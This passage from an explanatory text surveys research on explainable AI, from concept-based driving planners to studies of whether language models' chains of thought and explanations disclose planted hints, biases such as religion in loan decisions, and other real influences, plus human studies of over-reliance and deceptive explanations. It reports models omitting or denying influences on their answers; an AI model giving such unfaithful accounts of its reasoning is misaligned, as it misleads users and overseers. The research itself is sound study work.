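In CW-Net, R′ receives only the concept probabilities, so together they determine the planner's choice. Which of them mattered depends on how R′ uses them. Motional's engineers claim more than this design guarantees. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026) writes that if the car brakes, a particular concept triggered the braking and the car can report which one.

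Take an invented planner with two concepts that brakes when

0.1 × P(close to another vehicle) + 5 × P(close to cyclist)

is more than 0.5. The screen shows 72% for the vehicle and 12% for the cyclist. The total is 0.072 + 0.600 = 0.672, so the car brakes, and the driver naturally looks at the vehicle. But if the vehicle's probability were zero, the total would be 0.600 and the car would still brake. If the cyclist's probability were zero, the total would be 0.072 and it would drive on. The decision passed only through the concepts, and the concept at the top of the screen did not cause it.

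CW-Net compares candidate paths, but the screen shows the probabilities only for the path that the planner chose. If "approaching stopped vehicle" has the same high probability on every candidate path, and R′ roughly adds up its inputs, the concept raises or lowers all the rewards equally and has no effect on the choice. The choice depends on how the probabilities differ between the chosen path and the rejected ones, and the driver doesn't see those differences.

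In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) set out to measure and reduce the problem. The work comes mainly from MIT, and its authors include Julie Shah, a senior author of the CW-Net study. The main test uses a flight simulator in which one aircraft follows another and a model controls the follower's pitch and roll. The four concepts form two pairs, lead or lag pursuit and climb or dive, and exactly one concept from each pair is present at any time.

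The test compares, for example, moments labelled "lead pursuit, climb" with similar moments labelled "lag pursuit, climb". The pursuit label changes, while climb stays present and dive stays absent. The researchers take the model's own concept values from both sets, feed mixtures of them to its final stage, and switch one group of concepts at a time from one set's values to the other's. They use these switches to calculate a Shapley value for each group, then look at the concepts whose labels did not change. Climb may legitimately affect the command, because an aircraft can climb in different ways. Dive is absent from both sets, so if its value changes the command, the model is responding to something the label does not describe.

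Repeating this for the other swaps gives the share of the effect that comes from concepts marked present, which should be close to 100%. The researchers ran the same test on CarRacing, a simple driving simulator with the concepts "left", "right" and "straight". They compared CW-Net and a standard concept bottleneck with their own model, the Causal Concept Wrapper Network (CCW-Net).

| Task | Earlier model | CCW-Net's structure alone | CCW-Net with causal training |
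|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft control | 50.0% (CW-Net) | 88.1% | 94.5% |
| CarRacing | 33.1% (CW-Net) | 87.5% | 89.8% |
| Bird classification | 41.6% (standard bottleneck) | 91.3% | not used |

CW-Net's figures are what one would expect if the concept names made no difference. At any time, two of the four aircraft concepts are present and account for half of the effect, while one of the three driving concepts is present and accounts for a third. Yet CW-Net identified the aircraft concepts correctly in 91% of cases for pursuit and 98% for climbing or diving, so recognising concepts accurately is no evidence that a model acts on them. CW-Net also scored 0.998 out of 1 for aircraft on another common check, which measures whether a model keeps its concepts separate internally, so that check failed to reveal the problem too.

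Most of CCW-Net's improvement comes from its structure. It represents each concept as a list of numbers, or vector. The vector's magnitude indicates whether the concept is present, and its direction can describe the form the concept takes, such as a steep or gentle climb in aircraft control. For driving and birds, a single number per concept was enough. Training pushes the vectors of absent concepts towards zero, and the final stage is designed so that a zero vector adds nothing to the output.

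The causal training adds penalties for breaking three rules. h(0) is the output with every concept switched off, and Δ(j) is the change in output when only concept j is switched on.

- Necessity: if a concept is absent, replacing its vector with one that it might have had when present should not change the output.
- Sufficiency: h(0) plus the Δ(j) of the concepts that are present should equal the output that an expert would give.
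- Independence: the difference between the actual output and h(0) should equal the sum of all the Δ(j).

The invented lender breaks the independence rule because its 40 points apply only when full cards and a short history are switched on together. The second lender follows the rule because its formula adds up points for each feature separately. Training for independence therefore pushes a model towards decisions that are easy to explain one concept at a time. If the task really depends on a combination, the designer would have to make that combination its own concept, such as "full cards with a short history".

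If a model followed the necessity rule perfectly, artificially switching on an absent concept would not change its decision. A driver therefore could not switch on "close to cyclist" to find out whether the planner would brake for one. De Santis and colleagues instead count absent concepts as reasons for a decision, and their explanations list them as "NOT" followed by the concept's name. That seems right for many decisions, since the absence of a late payment is a good reason to approve a loan.

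In the aircraft and driving tests, the table's percentages divide up only the effect of concepts whose own labels stayed the same. They don't measure how large that effect was compared with the effect of the concept that changed, so CW-Net's stray effects could be big or small. In the bird test, the researchers instead set one concept at a time to absent and measured how much the output changed, because the 112 bird attributes don't come in pairs that could be swapped. CCW-Net's design already brings absent concepts close to zero, so setting them to zero was bound to change little. That is a real advantage of the design, but it makes the 91.3% less surprising.

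CCW-Net also copied the original model less closely than CW-Net in one task, CarRacing, where its average squared error was 0.042 compared with 0.0015, though both could complete the track. In aircraft control the two were almost equal.

Rountree and colleagues trained CW-Net's architecture on their own simulated tasks, which have three or four concepts. None of these tests used Motional's car, so the 50% and 33% do not measure the planner that stopped beside the traffic cone. They show that a network with CW-Net's structure can pass every decision through its concepts and still respond to absent concepts as much as to present ones. The same kind of test could show whether the car's planner did so.

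Such a test would be especially useful where the concept labels are unreliable. When Rountree and colleagues made 10% of the labels wrong in another set of aircraft runs, the share carried by present concepts fell from 97.3% to 71.6%, while concept accuracy hardly changed. The share fell much less, to 93.3%, when only a tenth of the data was labelled. M-CBM uses GPT-4.1 to label pictures 25 at a time because that is cheaper and only slightly less accurate than labelling them one at a time. For a method like this, it may be better to buy fewer labels and check them more carefully.

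## Language models that state their own reasons

A language model can explain a decision in ordinary sentences when asked, without a list of concepts or a special design. Suppose a lender shows a language model the refused applicant's file and asks for a decision, and the model answers "refuse". When the lender asks why, the model writes that the applicant's credit cards are near their limits and their credit history is short. Those may be the real reasons for its answer, but the way the model produced the explanation doesn't guarantee that they are.

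A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, then picks one and adds it to the text. It writes its explanation the same way, adding whatever is likely to follow the file, the decision and the lender's question. Early training adjusts the model to predict text that people wrote, and later training rewards replies that people prefer or that reach the right answer. A convincing reason earns those rewards whether or not it is the real one. Ordinary training never compares the explanation with the computation behind the answer, which may be why Claude described carrying the 1 in a sum it had worked out differently.

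Reasoning that a language model writes before its answer, known as a chain of thought, can influence the answer because the model's earlier output becomes part of its input, whereas reasons written afterwards cannot. Reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, usually keep them separate from the reply to the user. If the lender's model first writes "nearly full cards and a short history, so high risk" and then "refuse", those words may have contributed to the refusal. But unlike the predictor in a rationale model, the lender's model still has the whole file as input, so the refusal may have depended on something it never wrote down.

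Researchers can alter a chain of thought to measure how much it affects a model's answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023 by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes, and found that the effect varied substantially from task to task. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) cites a finding by Boppana and colleagues that models often settle on an answer early, then keep writing reasoning that does little to change it.

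### Planting a hint

Nobody can simply look up the true reason for a language model's answer, so researchers plant one. They ask a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. If the answer switches to B, the hint very probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it. The score counts only those cases:

disclosure rate = switched answers whose explanation mentions the hint ÷ all switched answers

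If a hint changes 40 out of 100 answers and the model mentions the hint in 10 of those 40, the rate is 25%. The other 60 questions don't affect the rate.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. For example, they attributed an answer to an authority, or arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct answers followed a pattern. According to Young, these cues systematically changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought never mentioned them.

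In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models, using six kinds of hint. Some were innocent, such as a previous answer to the question, and others improper, such as an answer from a leaked source. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. Chen and colleagues also studied reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. When this training led models to exploit hints more, they still mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), some reasoning models have even denied seeing a hint that demonstrably affected their answer.

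Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's developer and training method predicted its disclosure rate better than its size did.

Those rates cover the chain of thought, which users often don't read or can't see. In the companion study, Young took 10,506 cases where a model had chosen the wrong answer suggested by a hint, and searched the reasoning and the final reply separately for words related to the hint.

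| Words related to the hint appear in | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and reply | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Reply only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the replies would have missed the hint in two-thirds of cases. GPT-OSS-120B, a downloadable model from OpenAI, did not mention the hint in any of its 819 replies, although related words appeared in 93% of its chains of thought. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the highest disclosure rate of the 12 models, yet in 92.5% of its cases the words appeared only in the reasoning. Young hypothesizes that training causes this difference, not any intention to deceive, because rewards for correct answers do not encourage a model to mention the hint in its reply.

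The figures are uncertain. The search terms included ordinary words such as "pattern", "source" and "consistent", which can appear by chance, and the search would miss a paraphrase. The 10,506 cases may also include wrong answers that the model would have given without any hint. Young found that three ways of judging disclosure, applied to nearly the same set of cases, gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but the difference between reasoning and replies is too large for these problems to explain.

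*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. A model might reason honestly about a question and use the hint only to choose between two answers that still seemed possible. This is a fair defence of the reasoning as a whole, but in the cases that count towards the score, the hint decided the answer, so someone who asks why the model chose B needs to know about it.

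A bigger problem is that strong models switch their answers to follow planted hints less and less often, which leaves the test with few switched answers to examine. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) call this a vanishing signal in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company said it had no viable dedicated test of whether the model's reasoning was faithful.

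### Changing one fact in the question

Details in a question may sway a model even when no one planted them to do so. In *Walk the Talk?*, a study from MIT and Microsoft, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman, each with a short description, was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman in 74 of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the candidates' sexes and changed nothing else, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never sex.

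To turn such comparisons into a score, Matton and colleagues first measure how much each concept in a question affects the answers:

effect = average of D(answers after the change, original answers)

D(P, Q) = Σ P(y) × ln[ P(y) / Q(y) ]

P(y) is the probability of answer y after the change, Q(y) is its probability before, and the average is over the different changes made to the concept. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the change makes no difference to these probabilities and grows as they shift. For the nurse question it is 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42.

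They then measure how often the model's explanations imply that the concept mattered, and calculate the correlation between the two measures across the concepts in the question. A score near 1 means the explanations cite influential concepts often and the others rarely, while a negative score means they tend to do the reverse.

One of their questions describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements, the rich man checks the oven temperature, and the question is which of them is generally incompetent. These are the results for GPT-4o:

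| Concept | Effect on the answers | Explanations that cite it |
|---|---|---|
| The men's wealth | 0.64 | 0% |
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 100% |
| The event they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0% |

The correlation calculated from these columns alone is −0.50. Matton and colleagues report −0.34, with a 90% range from −0.92 to 0.28, because their statistical method also uses data from the other questions. Three concepts are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, but the table clearly shows the omission of wealth.

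GPT-4o almost always answered that nobody could tell which man was incompetent, and gave the story's ambiguity as its reason. But when Matton and colleagues removed mentions of the men's wealth, which made the story no less ambiguous, GPT-4o frequently picked the man who had asked for help. The researchers think safety training had taught GPT-4o to avoid judging people when a question mentions their social position, which is not the reason it gave.

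Over 30 questions of this type, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 questions from medical licensing exams, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. The ranges around these scores overlap so much that the order is uncertain. A model can also score higher and still make worse omissions, since GPT-3.5 left out the influence of social bias more often than GPT-4o did. In one medical question, about a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, her mental state on arrival had the largest effect of any concept on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers (0.32), but the model's explanations never cited it. They always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07, so a doctor checking the explanation would have focused on the wrong concept.

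Matton and colleagues used GPT-4o to list the concepts and rewrite the questions, and GPT-4o sometimes made mistakes. Their method can also fail when two concepts are closely related, because changing one leaves the same information in the other.

The same approach has exposed unstated influences on loan decisions. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had one language model propose details that might sway another, then added and removed each detail in up to 2,500 artificial loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the application identified them as members of a minority religion. Only 12.4% of the responses in which the decision flipped cited religion as a reason. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the model treated the applicant's debt as an insurmountable concern in one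 and as outweighed by their creditworthiness in the other.

Either explanation would look reasonable by itself, and the problem is visible only when the two are compared. Religion may not have caused every flip, because language models sometimes give different answers to the same question. But chance alone would produce about as many flips in one direction as in the other, and here one direction was clearly more common.

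### Predicting the model's next decision

Simulatability is how well someone who has seen an explanation can predict what the model does on other inputs. Mayne and colleagues measured it on seven datasets, with subjects including heart disease, staff turnover and income. A language model made a decision about one record and explained it. A second language model, the predictor, then guessed what the first would decide about a similar record, usually a real one that differed in one or two features. It guessed once without the explanation and once with it. The score is

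normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose the predictor gets 70 of 100 guesses right without the explanations and 79 with them. It has gained 9 of a possible 30 points, a normalised gain of 30%.

All 18 models in the study had a positive gain, from 11.0% to 36.5%. With the best explanations, the predictors made about a third fewer mistakes. The gain varied by subject, from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes. Mayne and colleagues averaged the results of five predictors to avoid depending on one.

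To test whether any sensible explanation would help a predictor just as much, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The original explanations did better in all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the normalised gain was 35.9% with a model's own explanations and 31.7% with another model's. Mayne and colleagues see this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. It also suggests that the advantage is small, since roughly nine-tenths of the benefit remained when the explanations came from models that had no access to the decision beyond the question and the answer.

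Some explanations made predictions worse. Among the ten models for which the study lists a figure, between 5.8% and 15.1% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong guess. GPT-5.2 gave one such explanation when deciding whether a car should go straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight on, explaining that when the numbers were equal it would follow the principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, contrary to that principle.

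No explanation could have made the predictions perfect, because the models' answers vary from run to run. Mayne and colleagues calculated that this randomness limited the possible gain to 77.8% for one model, Qwen3-32B. The actual gain was 35.6%, so most of the shortfall from 100% must have other causes. The predictors were also language models, and people may learn more or less from the same explanations. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, which their makers have since replaced with more capable ones.

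### Counterfactuals that the model writes itself

A language model can also explain its decision with a counterfactual, which anyone can check by running the model again. If the lender's model writes that it would have approved the applicant if they had paid down their credit cards, the lender can change the card balances in the file and see whether the model approves the application.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested this on ten models with between 1 billion and just over 70 billion parameters. Each model judged a text, for example whether a film review was positive or negative. It then edited the text as little as it could to reverse its verdict, and judged the edited version. The researchers counted how often the verdict changed.

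Larger models were much better at this. Each doubling in size was associated with a rise of 12 percentage points in the share of reversed verdicts, after allowing for the task, the prompt and the family of models. At that rate, the share would be 72 points higher for a model with 64 billion parameters than for one with 1 billion. The trend has to level off, since the share cannot exceed 100%.

However, reversing a verdict is only weak evidence of self-knowledge. Changing "dull" to "gripping" would change the verdict of almost any system that judges film reviews, so a model can succeed through a general understanding of reviews, which is better in larger models. The other tests found no such steady improvement. Normalised gain rose with size among the Qwen 3 models but showed no clear trend among the commercial models, and in Matton and colleagues' tests the oldest model scored highest.

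Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to identify the key evidence for their verdict before editing the text. The edits became smaller and fell more often on passages that people had marked as important, but they reversed fewer verdicts, so the explanations were more plausible and less faithful.

### Useful on average, wrong in a particular case

The findings on prediction, which sound encouraging, don't conflict with the findings on hints, which sound damning. Suppose the lender's language model refuses applicants who have both nearly full credit cards and a short credit history, and also refuses everyone from one district. Its explanations mention only the cards and the credit history. Out of every 100 applicants, two are refused only because of their district.

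Someone who could predict 70 of the 100 decisions without the explanations might predict 98 with them, a normalised gain of 28/30, or 93%. A test that moved applicants into the district and looked for any mention of the district in the explanations would give a disclosure rate of zero. Both results would be correct, because the explanations would describe the model well in general but give a false reason to the two people with the strongest grounds for complaint.

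An influence as small as the 3.7 points for religion would hardly affect a predictor's accuracy. Averages can also hide new mistakes, because a rise from 70 to 79 correct guesses might come from 12 corrections and three new errors. The tests also sample different situations. Hint tests look only at cases where something the model should perhaps have ignored changed its answer, whereas prediction tests mostly use ordinary records. In Mayne and colleagues' income data, misleading explanations were more common when a person's education or occupation changed, but not when their sex or race did. Many failures there probably occurred because a complicated rule is hard to explain in a few sentences, rather than because the explanation left out a reason that would look bad.

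### An objection to the tests

All these tests change the input and observe the output. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that this doesn't suit language models. A model may answer the same question differently on two runs, or after a comma is removed, so a different answer doesn't imply different reasons. A model may also answer from what it learned in training rather than from the text, and some still detect a sentiment after every emotional word is removed. Edited text can also cause a model to refuse, or contain patterns that the model picks up without the researchers noticing.

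These are good reasons to distrust one run on one edited question, but a careful test can deal with most of them. Matton and colleagues collected 50 responses to each question, which reduced the effect of any single odd answer. Mayne and colleagues estimated the effect of randomness and mostly used real records instead of edited ones. Researchers can address the comma problem by comparing the edit they are studying with edits that should not matter. If a comma does reverse a loan decision, it is part of the reason for that decision, even if that seems absurd, and an explanation that mentions only income is incomplete. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves accept that when changing the words a model cites does not affect its answer, this can be evidence that the explanation is unfaithful.

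They also argue that language models have no access to the process that produced their answers, and so are unlikely to be introspecting when they explain themselves. This is a reasonable description of ordinary training, but it goes too far as a claim about what is possible. In the usual design, a model writing its explanation can use numbers it computed while reading the question and choosing the answer, so some trace of the real reason may be available to it, even if it was never trained to report it.

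Herrewijnen and colleagues would prefer to judge self-explanations by whether they help people make good decisions. But they concede that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so their standard still requires tests of faithfulness.

### Training models to report their influences

Special training might reward faithful reports even if ordinary training doesn't. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, a study from MIT and the research organisation Transluce, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used experiments to generate correct explanations, then trained models to reproduce them. In one task, they added a hint to a multiple-choice question and recorded the answers that the model Qwen3-8B gave with and without it. They then trained a copy of Qwen3-8B to predict, from the question and the hint, whether removing the hint would change the original model's answer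 and, if so, what the new answer would be.

In another task, while the model completed "Paris is the capital of", the researchers replaced some of its internal numbers with those from "Rome is the capital of". The copy of the model had to predict whether the answer would still be France. For comparison, they gave a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, the same training. The table shows how often each model got the whole prediction right.

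| Model that explains Qwen3-8B | Removing a hint | Replacing internal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

The untrained model predicted a change in only 8.6% of the hint cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that about half the answers would change. Training greatly improved its predictions, and a trained copy explained Qwen3-8B better than the other model did.

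The advantage may come more from the similarity between the explaining model and the model it explains than from introspection. A copy of Qwen3-8B tends to give the same answers as the original, so it could do well on the hint task by working out what it would have answered itself. A third task was to describe what different internal features of Llama-3.1-8B respond to. The slightly older Llama-3-8B scored 77.0 out of 100 and Llama-3.1-8B itself scored 76.2, a difference within the margin of error. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 74.1 at best. Li and colleagues conclude that the similarity between two models' internal numbers predicts how well one can explain the other.

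The resemblance is still useful in practice. On the third task, the copy reached 71% to 89% of its final performance, depending on the measure, with only 0.8% of the training examples. This matters because producing correct explanations takes substantial resources. But Li and colleagues trained a separate explainer for each task, and each answers one narrow type of question about a fixed model. None writes the kind of open-ended explanation that an applicant would read. Li and colleagues advise checking such reports against direct experiments when the stakes are high.

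Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, worked on the open-ended explanations themselves. They inserted either a random word or an opinion, such as a remark that a teacher believes the answer is A, and noted whether it changed the model's decision. A faithful explanation mentions the insertion if it changed the decision and leaves it out otherwise. Their score is the correlation between changing the decision and getting a mention. Take 100 cases, half of them with changed decisions. If the model mentions the insertion in 40 of the 50 cases where it mattered and in 10 of the 50 where it didn't, the score is

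(40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / (50 × 50) = 0.60

A model that always mentions the insertion, or never does, scores zero.

The researchers first trained two models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, to answer yes or no when asked whether the inserted word had changed their decision. The training raised the correlation between their answers and the truth from close to zero to between 0.54 and 0.66. But when the models explained a decision in their own words, they often wrote that the inserted word had not affected it, even when it had.

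Reinforcement learning closed much of that gap. Cheah and colleagues rewarded models whenever their explanations mentioned an insertion that mattered or omitted one that didn't. The explanations then scored 0.40 to 0.66 on the kind of insertion used in training, and up to 0.69 on question sets the models had not trained on.

The training carried over poorly from one kind of influence to another. Llama3.1-8B, trained only on random words, scored 0.178 on inserted opinions. Training on opinions did not similarly help with random words, and Qwen3-8B showed no such transfer in either direction. A model that has learned to mention a teacher's opinion may therefore still leave out an applicant's religion. Explanations also became shorter, especially when the model detected no influence, which lowers the risk of a false mention but gives the reader less information.

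The size of the gains is also uncertain. Cheah and colleagues determined which insertions reversed the model's decisions before training and kept those labels throughout. But an insertion that reversed a decision before training may not do so afterward. Part of the improvement may have come from decisions changing to match the old labels rather than from more accurate explanations.

Cheah and colleagues' models wrote their explanations after the decision. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) instead trained the reasoning that comes before the answer, using arithmetic problems with hints. Three-quarters of the hints in training were correct, so a model could score about 75% by copying them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the answer depended more directly on the prompt and less on the written reasoning. Four modified training methods strengthened the link between reasoning and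 answer and made the use of hints more visible. One of them also led to substantially more correct answers when the hint was wrong, which suggests that the model relied on hints less, as well as mentioning them more.

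## Whether explanations help the people who read them

A faithful explanation can still fail its readers, who may misread it, ignore it or trust it too much. Many of the tests described so far involved no human readers, and some used a second language model to stand in for one. Researchers who study people measure four different outcomes:

- Understanding: whether readers know how the model works, such as which features it uses.
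- Prediction: whether they can tell what the model will do in a new case, as in CW-Net's driver studies.
- Trust: how much they rely on the model, judged by their own ratings or by how often they follow its advice.
- Better decisions: whether their own final decisions become more accurate.

An explanation can improve one of these outcomes and worsen another. Suppose a doctor checks 100 X-rays for fractures with the help of a model that is right about 80 of them. These figures are invented:

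| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 75 of 80 | 78 of 80 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 8 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Times the doctor follows the model | 83 | 94 |
| Correct final decisions | 87 | 82 |

The explanations make the doctor trust the model more, but they also lead to five more mistakes. Researchers call the tendency to accept wrong advice over-reliance. If the doctor had accepted 11 wrong answers instead of 16, the harm would have cancelled the benefit, and the doctor would have made 87 correct decisions.

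### Seeing how a simple model works

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested the intuitive idea that people who can see how a model works will be better at noticing its mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model calculated each price by adding up amounts based on either two or eight features. Some people saw the formula, including the amount added for each bathroom, and others saw only the predicted price. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so only the presentation of the model could explain differences between the groups.

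In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's output. They also reported slightly more confidence in the model, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, than people who saw the eight-feature version without its formula. But they followed its predictions no more closely. Doing so would have helped them, since the model was more accurate than they were on ordinary apartments.

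The researchers then showed people an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price was far too high. People who could see the formula, including the $350,000 figure, corrected this price less than people who couldn't. The same thing happened when 750 new people did the task with prices scaled down to typical American levels.

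This finding depends on a single invented apartment. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the groups did not differ significantly in how far they moved away from the model's price. All the groups with a model did worse on that apartment than people without one.

Too much information seems to have been the problem. People who saw all eight numbers in the formula were the worst at predicting the model and made the largest errors on ordinary apartments. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they knew about the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. In the fourth, the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared when people saw a note pointing out the apartment's odd layout. A simple warning that a case is unusual may help people catch errors more than showing them how the model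 works.

### Making decisions with a model's advice

Many earlier studies had found that explanations improve people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the model in these studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study, people alone identified deceptive reviews with 51% accuracy, people helped by the model with 75%, and the model alone with 87%, so leaving the people out would have raised accuracy further. In such studies, anything that makes people follow the model more tends to raise their accuracy, even if it doesn't help them recognize when the model is wrong.

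Bansal and colleagues therefore chose examples on which people and the model were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge beer reviews, judge book reviews or answer logic questions from a law-school entrance exam. After screening, about 100 people remained in each version of each task. One version showed the model's answer and its confidence, while others added an explanation. For the reviews, some explanations highlighted the words LIME scored highest. People earned a bonus for getting more than 90% of the reviews right, so they couldn't earn it by blindly following a model that was right 84% of the time.

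On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. They were right 89% of the time when they saw the model's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. Explanations gave no significant benefit on this task or the other two.

Explanations often raised accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. Book reviews were an exception, because highlighting the reasons for the model's answer improved accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Most people could spot the model's mistakes on these reviews without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that people learned to rely on the model less.

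In another version of the experiment, one of the researchers chose the most convincing phrases by hand, and people saw the case for both answers whenever the model's confidence was low. On beer reviews, 70% of people found the model's assistance helpful in this version, compared with 57% when they saw no explanations. This version would have ranked best on user satisfaction, but people's decisions were not significantly more accurate than when LIME chose the phrases.

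The broadest evidence comes from an MIT paper, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured effects with Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. A positive value means people working with AI did better than the alternative.

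| People with AI, compared with | Hedges' g | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Whichever was better alone, people or AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| People alone, where people were better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI alone, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Explanations made no significant difference to how well people working with AI performed compared with people alone, or compared with the better of people alone and AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should put less effort into studying explanations and more into studying how to divide work between people and AI.

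The pooled result is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from comparing experiments that differed in many other ways. It also combines good and bad explanations of every kind, so benefits in some experiments could cancel out harm in others. Most of the experiments predate explanations by today's language models. But Bansal and colleagues randomly assigned people to versions with and without explanations and reached the same conclusion.

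The last two rows of the table suggest why explanations so often fail. In one experiment in the collection, people identified birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. At detecting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, people who are bad at a task probably can't judge the AI's reasons either, although they need the help most.

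### False explanations and changes of belief

A language model can write a convincing explanation for a wrong answer. The MIT Media Lab study *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of such explanations on 589 people in the United States. Each person rated 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI system's verdict on each and could then change the rating. About half of the verdicts were wrong. Some people saw only the verdict, "true" or "false", and others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an early language model.

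The researchers had made GPT-3 complete sentences beginning "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because", so its explanations were arguments for a verdict chosen in advance, not accounts of how a model had reached one. When a model explains its own answer in the ordinary way, readers can't easily tell which of the two they are reading.

The table shows the estimated effects on belief, in points on the five-point scale.

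| Headline | Effect of a wrong verdict alone | Further effect of a false explanation |
|---|---|---|
| False | +0.71 | +0.32 |
| True | −1.72 | −0.72 |

The explanations made the wrong verdicts over 40% more damaging. People who did well on a test of careful thinking were not significantly protected, and people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were somewhat more likely to believe it after a false explanation.

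False explanations also changed ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.29 points for false headlines and 0.40 for true ones. Danry and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance, but they suggest that false explanations may be more novel or emotional. Part of the gap may also reflect people's initial ratings. Someone who already rates a true headline 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation, but down by three after a false one.

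Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, reduced this problem by choosing topics on which people were undecided. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with a language model instructed to argue for or against it. The model could persuade people in either direction, but large changes in belief were more common when it argued against the theory. This confirms that AI arguments can spread false beliefs, but not that false arguments are generally more persuasive than honest ones. The experiments used conversations rather than single explanations, so they don't directly repeat the headline study.

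Costello and colleagues also found that the danger depends on how developers set up the model. Telling it to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracies, and one recent model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. Later corrections reversed the false beliefs.

More hopefully, Danry and colleagues conclude that teaching people logic could help protect them, based on how people responded to logically invalid explanations. An explanation is logically valid if its truth would guarantee the verdict. Suppose a headline says that a city will close its main library. "True, because the city closed two swimming pools last year" is invalid, because the city could close the pools and still keep the library open. People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the explanations were invalid than when they were valid, a difference roughly equal to the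 amount that explanations had added to belief.

The results for true headlines make this doubtful. If readers had noticed the bad logic, they should have dismissed the false explanation and believed the true headline more. Instead, their estimated belief was 0.31 points lower, though the difference was not statistically significant. Perhaps weak explanations make people doubt a headline, whatever the verdict. The study used only 28 headlines, so the valid and invalid explanations may also have differed in other ways.

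The 2024 preprint *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* included trivia as well as headlines. One sample item, "The black box in a plane is black," is labelled true, although flight recorders are orange, so the explanation labelled deceptive was the correct one. The 2025 results cover only headlines.

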